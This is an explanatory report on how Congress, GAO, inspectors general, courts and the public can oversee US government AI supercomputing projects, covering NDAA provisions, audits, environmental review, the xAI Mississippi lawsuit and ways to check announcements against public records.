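Critics of the any-lawful-use term argue that "lawful" means little when the government interprets the law in secret. The best example is the NSA's phone records programme, which from 2006 collected records of most Americans' calls. A secret court had approved the reading of the Patriot Act behind it, so the officials who ran it would have called it lawful. The public learned of the programme in 2013 only because Edward Snowden leaked documents, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the statute had never authorized it.

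Internal rules stricter than the law can be clear and still disappear, as the 2024 framework did, or be overridden by a waiver the public never sees. Vendor limits are no more reliable, because a vendor that can't observe classified use can't tell whether anyone follows them.

Congress could answer both sides by writing limits into law. Elected officials would then have set the limits, and no secretary could waive them alone. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Those rules aren't binding unless they become law, and the annual defense authorization act, which usually includes such rules, was still pending in early December.

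## Oversight by Congress, auditors and the courts

Congress writes more rules for military AI every year, but most of them require the Defense Department to report something, and few forbid anything. These reports restrain the department only if outsiders can check them. Congressional committees, auditors and judges can all do some of that checking. Their powers differ most over classified work, which the public can't check.

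| Overseer | What it can demand | What it can see of classified work |
|---|---|---|
| Armed Services Committees | Testimony, documents and reports from the Defense Department and NNSA; the Senate committee also votes on senior nominees | Nearly everything, but the defense secretary can limit some secret programmes to the two senior members of each defense committee |
| Intelligence Committees | By law, the agencies must keep them "fully and currently informed" | Nearly everything, but the president can limit notice of some covert action to eight congressional leaders |
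| Appropriations Committees | A justification for each sum, which they can refuse to fund | Classified budget annexes, mostly through the defense and energy subcommittees |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Agency records, for which it can sue | Most defense and energy work, but intelligence agencies can withhold a good deal |
| Inspectors general | Their own agency's records, and contractors' records by subpoena | Everything in principle, but the defense secretary can stop an audit that touches war plans or intelligence |
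| Courts | Evidence from both sides, once someone with a concrete injury sues | Judges can read secret filings in private, but the government can sometimes withhold evidence altogether |

### The committees

Members of Congress can see classified information without a clearance because they are elected, but their staff must go through the usual investigation. A large computing project would be hard to hide from members because it needs land, electricity and billions of dollars, and the sums would appear in the annexes. Members have more trouble judging how well a model works or what people ask it. They can read a test report in a secure room but can't show it to an outside expert who has no clearance.

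No authorizing committee covers all the machines. The Armed Services Committees oversee the Defense Department and the weapons laboratories, while the House Science and Senate Energy committees oversee the open-science machines at Argonne and Oak Ridge. The Genesis Mission spans both areas. The energy and water appropriators fund both the weapons and science sides of the Energy Department, so they are best placed to ask whether security work is taking computing time from science.

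Congressional committees get the most attention when they withhold something, such as funding. In the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, Congress limited spending on a project to link the military services' command networks until the defense secretary produced a framework for measuring the project's progress. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists no such condition for the act's AI reports, so the department faces little penalty if it submits one late.

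The appropriators have complained mainly about how the department asks for money. The Senate Appropriations Committee noted in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, published in November 2026, that "a mere 50 percent" of the 2025 reconciliation money had been obligated almost a year after passage. Congress gave the department until 2029, so slow spending doesn't prove waste, but it weakens the case that reconciliation gets urgent projects moving sooner. The committee also added reporting requirements because it had been receiving details of the president's request late.

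### The fiscal 2026 defense authorization act

The House passed the act by 312 votes to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20, and President Trump signed it on 18 December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. The act has nearly two dozen provisions on AI, and the table lists those that matter most for oversight. Most of the dates come from *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). The report date for section 1512 comes from *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

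| Section | What it requires | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| 1061 | Written notice to the defense committees when the department waives its autonomous weapons directive | Within 30 days of each waiver |
| 1512 | A security policy for the department's AI, and a report on threats and safeguards | Report by 31 August 2026 |
| 1513 | Security standards for AI suppliers | Progress update by 16 June 2026 |
| 1531 | The department must consider energy needs when it plans data centers on bases | None |
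| 1533 | A team to write a standard assessment for AI models | Team by 1 June 2026, assessment method by 1 June 2027, major systems assessed by 1 January 2028 |
| 1535 | A steering committee of senior officials on advanced AI | Set up by 1 April 2026, report by 31 January 2027 |
| 6603 | Testing standards for common uses of AI in the intelligence agencies | None |

Section 1533 comes closest to an inspection of the models themselves, but it covers only "major" systems, defined as those that at least 500 people in the department use in a year, and excludes systems still in research or testing. A model that the department was training on its own supercomputer would therefore be exempt until it went into operational use, and a targeting tool for 300 analysts would be exempt permanently. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. Congress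 also set no minimum standard of performance, which is understandable given how fast the models change, so the department decides what counts as passing.

The steering committee must meet once every three months and write one report, but it has no staff or budget of its own. Congress did not require the department to announce that the committee exists, and Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign of it by 30 June 2026, three months after the deadline. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had asked Hegseth in March for a staff briefing on it. Sustained interest from one or two senators may help the committee more than the statute does.

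Section 1061 is narrower and better drafted. Each notice must be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary, and must explain the reason for the waiver, its duration and the weapon it covers. Earlier acts also require a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, and yearly reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the department approves and fields. The committees should therefore learn promptly what the rewritten directive contains. But if the new version loosens the requirements on weapons developers, the department will have less to waive and the committees will receive fewer notices.

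Section 6602 requires intelligence agency officials to track the safety, fairness and lawfulness of the AI they use, according to Lawfare. Section 6601 requires the NSA to write guidance on defending AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. Most of the results will go to the intelligence committees, so the public may never learn whether the agencies did either job well.

### The fiscal 2027 bills

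As of early December 2026, the fiscal 2027 defense authorization act had not become law. The House had passed its bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Eight days earlier, Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate version, which won 50 of the 60 votes it needed.

The House bill would create a programme to record, analyze and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities anywhere in the department. This could fill a gap, because staff today might treat damage done by an AI agent as an ordinary computer fault, and nobody elsewhere would hear of it. The programme's value to Congress depends on whether the final text requires the department to send its findings to the committees. The bill would also set up a framework to approve and install new models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee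 Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

The Senate committee's bill would establish a department-wide system for deploying AI agents and standardise how the services approve the security of their computers, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. Section 315 of the bill, U.S. Senate's *S. 4784* (2026), concerns how military land leases affect the electric grid. The bill relies heavily on reporting duties and in places limits officials' travel until they have met set objectives, according to Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*. Travel limits directly affect the officials responsible, which a late report rarely does.

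House appropriators also added language to their defense spending bill calling for scrutiny of proposed data centers on military bases (Picon, 2026, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*). The language concerns the Army's commercial leases more than the government's own supercomputers.

Democrats will run the committees from January. They plan bills on data centers' electricity costs, independent safety assessments of advanced models and companies' liability for harm, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth*. President Trump can veto bills but not hearings or subpoenas, so oversight is likely to change sooner than the law.

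### The Government Accountability Office

GAO usually audits an agency because a congressional committee has requested it or a law requires it. Its fullest recent report on military AI, published on 14 October 2026, responded to a request in the Senate report on the fiscal 2025 defense act. The GAO report covers "responsible AI", the Defense Department's term for testing systems, managing their risks and keeping people accountable for them.

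*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the Pentagon division in charge of this work had filled three of its 10 authorized posts as of February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being reorganized. In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan were incomplete. The council through which the services compare problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it had no charter defining members' roles or how often it should meet.

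Seven posts in the responsible-AI division are vacant. Congress has put the head of the office that contains the division in charge of the assessment team under section 1533, and the vacancies leave the office poorly prepared for that work. They don't prove that any system is unsafe, though. GAO surveyed 10 parts of the department about 10 uses of AI, and most had at least begun to set up oversight.

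The department accepted GAO's two recommendations, to write a charter and to address the staffing, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. GAO can't compel the department to carry them out. An earlier GAO review recommended that the department set a timetable for identifying its AI workforce, and GAO still listed that recommendation as open in September 2025. GAO has now asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act.

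GAO's April 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* reviewed 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including the Defense Department, and found that none of the four was systematically collecting lessons from them. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* reports that officials on an Army AI project warned that agencies often underestimate the cost of keeping computing infrastructure running, and that proposed licence fees for AI in one armored vehicle came to around $300,000 per vehicle per year. These warnings apply more strongly to the AI Arsenal, which had no public plan for its yearly costs after 2027.

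GAO's auditors can hold clearances, and they often write a classified report alongside a public one. But they depend on the department for a list of what to audit, and in 2022 GAO found that the Pentagon's inventory of AI activities left out the classified ones. GAO has even less access at the intelligence agencies, where a 2011 directive lets officials withhold information about core intelligence work. An audit of the agencies' $9 billion chip plan would probably have to come from the intelligence committees' own staff.

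The Energy Department's new machines have attracted less public auditing. GAO reviewed the national strategy for high-performance computing in 2021, four years before the Lux, Equinox and Solstice partnerships, and asked for better reporting and a more detailed plan. A congressional committee could ask GAO to audit those partnership agreements. GAO has a right to the department's records even when a vendor considers them confidential, so it could establish what share of Lux's cost AMD paid.

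### Inspectors general

An inspector general is an independent auditor and investigator inside an agency who reports both to its head and to Congress. On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them by email, including those at the Defense and Energy departments. The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal, and he gave neither. In September 2025 a federal judge in Washington held that the dismissals broke the law. She did not reinstate the eight who had sued, reasoning that the president could give the notice and dismiss them again.

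The offices kept working under acting heads. The dismissals did not silence the Defense Department's inspector general, which published a report in December 2025 criticizing Hegseth for sending details of a military strike over the Signal messaging app. The dismissals are more likely to prevent audits from starting, because an official who can be fired overnight has a reason to avoid awkward subjects, though nobody can count the audits prevented this way.

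Unlike most agency heads, the defense secretary can also stop an inspector general's audit that would require access to war plans, intelligence or certain other secrets, if he decides that national security requires it. The inspector general must then tell Congress within 30 days. An audit of a supercomputer used for targeting could easily require such access.

The inspector general's most important role in overseeing AI computing may be checking ordinary bookkeeping. The Defense Department failed each of its first eight full financial audits, for fiscal 2018 through 2025, partly because it could not reliably account for its property. GPUs are small, sell for tens of thousands of dollars each and lose value quickly. If the department bought hundreds of thousands of them, it would need better records than it has had.

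### Environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major action before taking it. The fullest study is an impact statement, but an agency can write a shorter assessment if the effects may be small. It needs no study if the action falls under a "categorical exclusion", a type of action that normally has no significant effect. Building a data center on a base, or leasing federal land for one, would ordinarily count as a federal action, but building a private data center on private land often would not.

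Outsiders can also use the environmental studies to learn about the facilities themselves. An impact statement gives the site, the size of the buildings, the source of power and the alternatives the agency rejected. A reader can use the power demand alone to estimate how many chips a building could hold.

Four changes have shortened this process since 2023.

- Congress set limits in 2023. An impact statement should normally take no more than two years and 150 pages, and an assessment one year and 75 pages.
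- In 2025 the White House withdrew the government-wide regulations that agencies had followed since 1978. The Defense and Energy departments replaced their own rules with procedures that are easier to change and leave them freer to skip a public draft.
- In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how much to study, and held that agencies need not examine the effects of separate projects upstream or downstream.
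- Executive Order 14318, the July 2025 order on data centers, tells agencies to find or create categorical exclusions for large data center projects. It also presumes that no review is needed when federal financial help covers less than half of a project's cost.

An agency that relies on an exclusion may produce a form of a page or two instead of the hundreds of pages it would once have written. Opponents can still sue, but they would have to show that the exclusion did not apply, and they would have little published analysis to attack. Winning a suit never let opponents veto a project, but it made the agency redo its study, causing a delay that opponents often wanted and developers often feared.

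The National Environmental Policy Act has always given the public little information about secret projects. In 1981 the Supreme Court held that the Navy did not have to publish an impact statement about storing nuclear weapons at a site in Hawaii, because the information was classified. The public therefore loses the most information from the shortened environmental review when projects are not secret, such as Army land leases and scientific supercomputers. Other statutes govern pollution permits and the right to sue over them. In Mississippi, the Justice Department has tried to stop such a suit.

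### The Mississippi case

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, trains its Grok models at Colossus 2, a private data center in Memphis. Gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, power it. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026, alleging that xAI had built a power plant without the permits that the Clean Air Act requires. Mississippi regulators had told xAI it needed no permits because the turbines sat on trailers and were "temporary" and "mobile". The complaint counted at least 27 turbines, totalling 495 megawatts. By October there were 69, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

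In June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. It argued that the suit threatened national security by seeking to cut off power to AI that supports military operations, and claimed that the federal government alone could end such suits. Its main evidence was a statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief. Terrill (2026), in *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury in a Mississippi AI*, reports that Stanley disclosed that US forces had used Grok to help send "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets" in the first four days of the war with Iran. Stanley added that users of the Maven system process nearly two billion tokens, or fragments of text, each day on the Pentagon's top-secret network.

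The statement revealed more about military AI than most reports to Congress have, but it supports the government's argument less than it seems to. Two billion tokens a day is about 23,000 a second, which a few modern racks of GPUs could probably handle. The turbines listed in the complaint could power thousands of racks. Stanley also said that without the plant xAI would lose capacity to train later versions of Grok, not that the version in use would stop. The Justice Department's own filing described Grok as one of four AI models that support critical operations on top-secret networks, according to Engadget's *Justice Department backs xAI in NAACP lawsuit over data center pollution*.

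Judge Debra Brown ruled on 19 October that the government could join the case but not end it. She found "no 'fairly possible' interpretation" of the Clean Air Act that would let the government dismiss a citizen's suit on its own, International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reported. She also wrote that the court did not consider the government's national security concerns relevant, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. The question was what the statute allows, and Congress had included no such exception.

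On 30 October she refused the company's own request for dismissal. She held that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan, and that the law letting citizens sue was constitutional, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). At that point she had not decided whether xAI broke the law or whether to grant the NAACP's request for an order to stop the turbines.

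National security may carry more weight when the judge considers the request for an injunction, because she must then weigh the public interest. In 2008 the Supreme Court lifted restrictions on the Navy's use of sonar off California for this reason, although the Navy had not finished its environmental study. That case was different because the Navy needed its own sonar for training, while the turbines belong to a supplier that could apply for permits. The department also has other suppliers.

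The government would be in a stronger position if it owned the plant. The Clean Air Act lets the president exempt a federal facility from many of the act's requirements, for a year at a time, if he finds that doing so is in the "paramount interest" of the country. A government-owned power plant for a Defense Department supercomputer could qualify, but a private developer's plant on leased Army land probably could not.

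### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI. It is separate from the Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office and from a similarly named Justice Department task force that prosecutes crimes involving AI. The White House has published little about it, so most of what follows comes from press accounts of its charter.

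Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force. According to Hindustan Times, its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Defense Department and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth are members. David Sacks, who used to lead the administration's AI policy, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government.

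The force has 120 days to report on the risks of AI, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. The report will go to President Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. If the 120 days began with the announcement, it is due on 1 February 2027, a day after the Pentagon steering committee's report to Congress. The charter also proposes examining whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about breaches, hacking and attempts to get around their safeguards. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) says the force will also look for ways to improve the government's response under its existing powers.

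The force has an obvious weakness as an overseer of government supercomputers, because several of its leaders are customers. Clayton's agencies want the $9 billion in chips. Michael negotiated with Anthropic over the limits on Claude, and his part of the department now includes the AI office that GAO criticised. The force will reportedly study mostly civilian risks, such as those to banks, power, farming and the water supply.

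Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, said that the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether it would produce concrete protections or serve as public relations. As members of the minority party, they had an interest in criticising it, but Trahan's legal point is sound. A president can dissolve a task force as easily as he created it, and President Trump had already cancelled his predecessor's rules on military AI with a single sentence. The task force can't fine companies or give anyone a right to sue. If it recommends that AI companies report every breach, the government could write that duty into its own contracts, but extending it to companies that don't sell to the government would generally take an act of Congress.

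## Checking an announcement against the public record

Most people can't demand documents from an agency, as committees, auditors and judges can, but they can look up whether Congress has funded a computer, who has agreed to supply it, where it will be installed, how fast it runs and who is responsible for its use. No single office has all this information, and each source leaves something out, usually whatever is secret.

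### Is there money in an enacted law?

Congress.gov, a free website run by the Library of Congress, has the text and status of every bill. Bill numbers begin with H.R. or S., and only a law has a public law number, such as 119-21 for the 2025 reconciliation law. When an article describes a programme's "funding" without pointing to a law, the money has often only been requested.

The next step is to find the budget line, and where to look depends on the kind of money the agency requested. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists AI among the priorities for which the Defense Department sought mandatory money, so a reader who searched only the regular appropriations bills for the AI Arsenal would have been looking in the wrong place.

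Classified spending is the main gap in this test. Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* reports that Senate appropriators in November proposed an extra $3.7 billion for military space launches, including a $2.1 billion "classified adjustment". The same bill pays for the intelligence agencies. *Defense, 2027*, from Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, gives a single total of nearly $1.1 trillion for those agencies and the Defense Department, so $9 billion for chips would not show in it.

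A law can also fund a project only once. As the Senate Appropriations Committee pointed out, stopgap laws do not extend reconciliation money, so a project that depends on it needs checking every year.

### Is there a published contract or agreement?

USAspending.gov lists federal contracts and grants, and SAM.gov carries invitations to bid and notices of awards. The Defense Department also announces its larger contracts each working day. Anyone can search these sites by agency and company. They have several gaps that matter for AI computers:

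- Defense Department contracts reach the public databases about 90 days late, and classified ones do not appear at all.
- A search for NVIDIA's contracts would miss the CRADA behind the Monterey machine.
- When the Energy Department buys a computer for a laboratory, the databases show its payments to the laboratory's operator. The operator's order to the computer maker is a subcontract, and public records of subcontracts are much patchier.
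- An order for classified cloud computing may show a sum and a vendor but no chips.

If the databases don't have the information, anyone can file a request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Agencies have 20 working days to answer, though complicated requests often take a year or more. They may withhold classified information, confidential business information and anything another statute protects, including Restricted Data. An intelligence agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists. FOIA covers only agency records. At the Energy Department's laboratories, many purchasing records fall outside it because they belong to the laboratory's operator under the standard contract.

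Records requests work best when they name a document. *NPS Unveils NVIDIA-Built AI Supercomputer* (Edwards, 2026) dates the Naval Postgraduate School's agreement with NVIDIA to December 2024, which is enough detail to request it. The agreement is probably short and unclassified. The school would very likely black out some of the terms, but it might release the clause on who owns the rack.

Some people instead ask their member of Congress to put the question to the company. This may now take longer because in late November President Trump told federal contractors to notify the White House of such requests and work with it on them, according to Defense Daily.

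### Is there a site that outsiders can see?

A large data center usually leaves public records. Its backup generators normally need a state air permit, even on federal land, and the permit lists their number and size. A modern rack of 72 GPUs draws about 130 kilowatts, so 30 megawatts of permitted generators could power roughly 200 racks, or 14,000 GPUs, and their cooling. That is an upper limit, since operators install spare generators. Environmental reviews and utility filings can support similar estimates. Los Alamos, for example, has sought a new transmission line across national forest land partly because its computers need more power.

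Satellite images show whether construction is under way. Free images from the European Sentinel satellites have a resolution of about 10 meters, so they show a large building going up but not what is on its roof. Commercial images are sharp enough for analysts to count the cooling units and estimate how much heat the computers inside produce.

These checks work for new buildings, but laboratories often put a new computer in the hall where an old one stood, and the Monterey rack uses the school's existing power and water. A data center that Amazon builds for the CIA may look like any other Amazon data center. The federal government also doesn't need a county building permit on its own land.

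The tables accompanying the annual military construction bill list projects on military bases by location. The Senate's fiscal 2027 version covers more than 280 projects, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request*. The AI Arsenal's buildings would not have been among them, because the department asked to pay for them with equipment money.

### Has anyone measured it?

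The TOP500 list ranks the world's fastest supercomputers every June and November. It relies on results submitted by the machines' owners, who run a standard program that solves a very large set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic, though the organisers publish the method and a false result would be embarrassing. Entry is voluntary. El Capitan is on the list even though its work is classified, but most commercial AI clusters and all known intelligence machines are absent.

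The 64-bit test also measures the wrong thing for an AI computer. MLPerf, a set of tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train a particular model. That is closer to what buyers want to know, but chip makers and cloud companies submit most of the results, and a government laboratory has little reason to submit its own.

If a machine has no result on either test, its announced speed is normally the chip maker's figure for one chip multiplied by the number of chips. The 2,200 exaflops announced for Solstice and Equinox was calculated this way, since neither machine existed to be measured.

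### Is there a rule on use, and a named official?

The Defense and Energy departments post their unclassified directives online. A 2020 executive order and a 2022 law also require many agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their uses of AI. White House guidance exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from listing their uses, and it excludes national security systems at other agencies. The Energy Department's inventory is therefore useful for Argonne, of little use for classified work at Los Alamos, and of no use for Monterey. It lists uses of AI, not the computers that run them.

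A reader should check the date on any rule. At a Senate hearing on 19 May, Under Secretary Emil Michael said the directive on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He cited the threat from adversaries and the lessons of the war in Iran, and said he expected such policies to change more often than before. It would be sensible to save a copy of the version in force.

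Some rules exist that the public cannot read. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in May that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had authorized the NSA to keep using Anthropic's model, and that the two sides were finalizing a classified contract. Officials said the contract would omit the "any lawful use" term and bar use of the model on Americans' data. If that is right, the NSA accepted the kind of limit that the Defense Department had punished Anthropic for seeking. But the public knows of this limit only through unnamed officials describing an unsigned document.

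### The results for five projects

"Not found" in the table means the item does not appear in the agencies' main announcements or in press coverage of them. A contract database or a state permit office may still have it.

| Test | AI Arsenal | Mission and Vision | Solstice and Equinox | Naval Postgraduate School machine | Intelligence agencies' chip plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted money | None | Congress funds the weapons computing programme yearly; sum for these machines not found | Congress funds Argonne's computing yearly; public share not found | Apparently none needed, since NVIDIA supplied the hardware | $9 billion not found; officials say $800 million is moving from other programmes |
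| Contract or agreement | Not found | HPE named as builder; contract and price not found | Partners named; terms not found | CRADA of December 2024; text not found | Not found |
| Site | "Multiple sites", none named | Los Alamos | Argonne | School campus | Not found |
| Measured performance | Impossible, nothing built | Impossible before delivery | Impossible before delivery | Not found | Not found |
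| Rule on use | Not found | General rules for NNSA computers; none found for these machines | Genesis Mission order and model agreements; none found for these machines | Open to students and faculty; written rule not found | Classified contract reported for one model |
| Named official | Not found | Brandon Williams, NNSA administrator | Darío Gil, who runs the Genesis Mission | Capt. Michael Owen, head of the school's AI task force | Not found |

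The AI Arsenal has drawn the largest headlines but does worst on the tests that matter most. The department published the size of its request, but everything after that is missing because Congress never provided the money. The intelligence plan has nearly as many gaps, but the government is probably keeping some of the missing items secret.

Jensen Huang and an admiral attended the ribbon-cutting for the Monterey machine, so its existence is not in dispute, but the agreement behind it has not been published. If it had been an ordinary purchase, a public database would at least list the price.

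### What has been delivered

The next table gives the furthest stage that public accounts confirm for every project in this group, as of early December 2026.

| Project | Furthest stage confirmed |
|---|---|
| El Capitan | Working since late 2024 |
| Venado | Working since 2024, on a classified network since 2025 |
| Lux | Working, open to users since November 2026 |
| Naval Postgraduate School machine | Working, launched July 2026 |
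| Doudna | Vendor chosen, due in 2026; opening not found |
| Discovery | Vendor chosen, delivery due in 2028 |
| Mission and Vision | Builder named, full deployment due in 2027 and 2028 |
| Equinox | Announced; missed its target of the first half of 2026 |
| Solstice | Announced; Argonne was seeking private investment in July 2026 |
| AI Arsenal | Requested, no appropriation |
| Intelligence agencies' chip plan | Requested, according to unnamed officials |

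Only four of these projects have produced a working machine. Two, El Capitan and Venado, predate the current administration's AI programme, and a third is a single rack. Lux is the only large machine announced since the start of 2025 that is known to be in use, so nobody can yet test most of what the government has announced since then.

### Announced twice: Mission and Vision

NNSA's July 2026 release "unveiled" its plans for Mission and Vision almost nine months after the Energy Department first announced them. Bennet, writing the next day, opened with NNSA's news and mentioned the earlier announcement only in the closing paragraph. A reader who saw both rounds of coverage could easily have mistaken the two machines for four.

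A reader can catch this by comparing the details. Both rounds of announcements name the same machines, built by HPE for Los Alamos with NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips. The July release added dates for a first test server and for full deployment, which a reader can check later. It gave no price, chip count or contract, so neither machine moves to a new stage in the table above.

NNSA's administrator also said that the Genesis Mission "calls for exactly these kinds of partnerships". President Trump launched that programme about four weeks after the October announcement, so the two machines can't have originated with it. Despite the similar names, Mission is a computer and the Genesis Mission is a programme. Los Alamos had been planning the computer for years under the code ATS-5, which is a better search term than "Mission" for older budget and technical papers.

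The same request can also make the news more than once. The April budget papers included the AI Arsenal money. DefenseScoop reported it as news in late May, and *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) summarised that report a few days later. The wider $350 billion package came up again when President Trump demanded it in June, and once more on 12 November, as Mesa reported. These stories were not false, but the sums had not changed and Congress had not provided the money.

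Projects can also reappear under another name. Adding Argonne's proposed "National Genesis Mission Supercomputing Center of Innovation" to Solstice would probably count the same 100,000 GPUs twice.

### "The Pentagon's most powerful supercomputer"

Military Times used that phrase to describe the Monterey machine. The phrase's accuracy depends on the kind of arithmetic measured and on which computers count as the Pentagon's.

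The table compares it with two others. Carpenter is a conventional supercomputer at the Vicksburg center. TX-GAIN is an AI machine that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a research center sponsored by the Defense Department, announced in October 2025. The figures are theoretical peaks in petaflops, calculated from the makers' specifications unless noted, and their second digit is not reliable.

| Machine | Simulation (64-bit) | AI (low precision) |
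|---|---|---|
| Monterey, 72 GPUs | About 0.2 | About 360 in 8-bit, 1,100 in 4-bit |
| Carpenter, Vicksburg, mostly CPUs | About 18 | About 140 in 8-bit |
| TX-GAIN, more than 600 GPUs | Not compared | 2,000, as announced |

The claim that Monterey is the "most powerful supercomputer" in the Pentagon is wrong for simulation, where Carpenter is something like 80 times faster. NVIDIA removed most of the 64-bit circuitry from this generation of GPU to make room for AI arithmetic, so the 36 CPUs in the Monterey rack contribute about as much to a 64-bit calculation as its 72 GPUs. Monterey would not have made the 2025 TOP500 lists, where the slowest machine ran at about 2.5 petaflops, more than ten times what Monterey could reach.

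The claim is much stronger for AI. Monterey is faster than Carpenter in 8-bit arithmetic and much faster in 4-bit, which suits running a trained model. Its GPUs also share data over very fast links, which a peak figure doesn't capture. But TX-GAIN has more than eight times as many GPUs as Monterey, and its announced speed is nearly double Monterey's best figure. The true gap could be smaller or larger, because "AI exaflops" is not a precisely defined unit.

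The phrase therefore holds only if the measure is AI arithmetic and the comparison leaves out Lincoln Laboratory, on the ground that a university runs it, and any classified machines. The school seems to have claimed less. The title of its announcement, which Edwards links to, calls the system the first DGX GB300 in the US military, which is a claim about the model of computer. Military Times also noted that the product is "billed as the highest-performing AI processing system available for enterprises". A reporter could easily turn that into a claim that the system is the best the Pentagon owns.

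### The Genesis Mission's deadlines

The executive order of November 2025 set deadlines for most of its tasks, but it is hard to check whether officials met them. The order mostly directs officials to identify or review things, or submit them to one another, and they can meet or miss these deadlines without the public seeing anything.

| Due | Task | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 challenges | The Energy Department published 26 in February |
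| 30 days after that list | Science adviser coordinates a longer list | Not found |
| 22 February 2026 | Identify available computing | Not found |
| 24 March 2026 | Identify first data and models, and plan to add more | Not found |
| 22 July 2026 | Review robotic laboratories | Not found |
| 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate a working platform on at least one challenge | The department demonstrated the platform in July |
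| 24 November 2026 | First yearly report to the president | Not found |

The February list was late only if the department also submitted it late inside the government, which outsiders can't check. The July demonstration came a month early, but the order asked for a demonstration on a national challenge, such as a problem in materials or fusion, and logging in to use a commercial model is a fairly small step toward that. The order says only that the secretary shall "seek to" demonstrate the platform, so a failed attempt would also have complied.

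The department did more on the tasks that had no deadline. An outsider can learn more about the Genesis Mission from the model agreements the department posted in July than from the deadlines.

### The Super Intelligence Office's website

Vincent reported that the Defense Department's AI office removed basic details about its priorities and structure, along with most of its officials' names, when it redesigned its website in November 2026.

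The complaints mainly concern the Maven targeting system. An anonymous source told Vincent that Army Col. Molly Solsbury no longer directed Maven and that several other senior posts were empty. Savan Kong, the department's first chief experience officer, who now runs an AI startup, said that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail." A former military official said that without transparency, misuse was a real risk. Others told her that companies, Congress and the troops who use these tools need to know who is accountable for them.

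Pentagon spokespersons declined to name Maven's director, did not directly answer a question about Solsbury's current job, and gave no updated account of the office's structure. The closest thing to an official reply is Cameron Stanley's earlier promise that the office's work would continue without interruption, which does not address who runs it.

The missing names may have an innocent explanation. The office has been changing the site in stages, so the names could return, or some people may not have been appointed yet. But a spokesperson could have briefly given either explanation and didn't.

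The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores copies of web pages, may hold earlier versions of AI.mil. The department's FOIA reading room has an organization chart of the office dated 13 February 2025. The chart is an example of the useful records that FOIA requests can produce, but it is a poor guide to the office in December 2026 because it is 21 months old and predates the new name.

### What should stay secret

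Agencies have good reasons to withhold some of these facts. A building that holds much of a country's military computing is an attractive target for missiles, sabotage and spies. If an adversary knew how many chips the NSA had, it could estimate how many intercepted calls the agency can process, and therefore how likely its own calls are to be noticed. Staff names help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to approach. Facts that look harmless individually can also reveal something sensitive when combined, so security officers dislike releasing even dull ones.

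The argument for secrecy is strongest for intelligence computing and for small systems near a battlefield, whose safety may depend on nobody knowing where they are. It is much weaker for large fixed sites. Foreign governments have better satellites than the public does and can find a data center that draws 100 megawatts, so keeping its address secret mostly works against people who live nearby.

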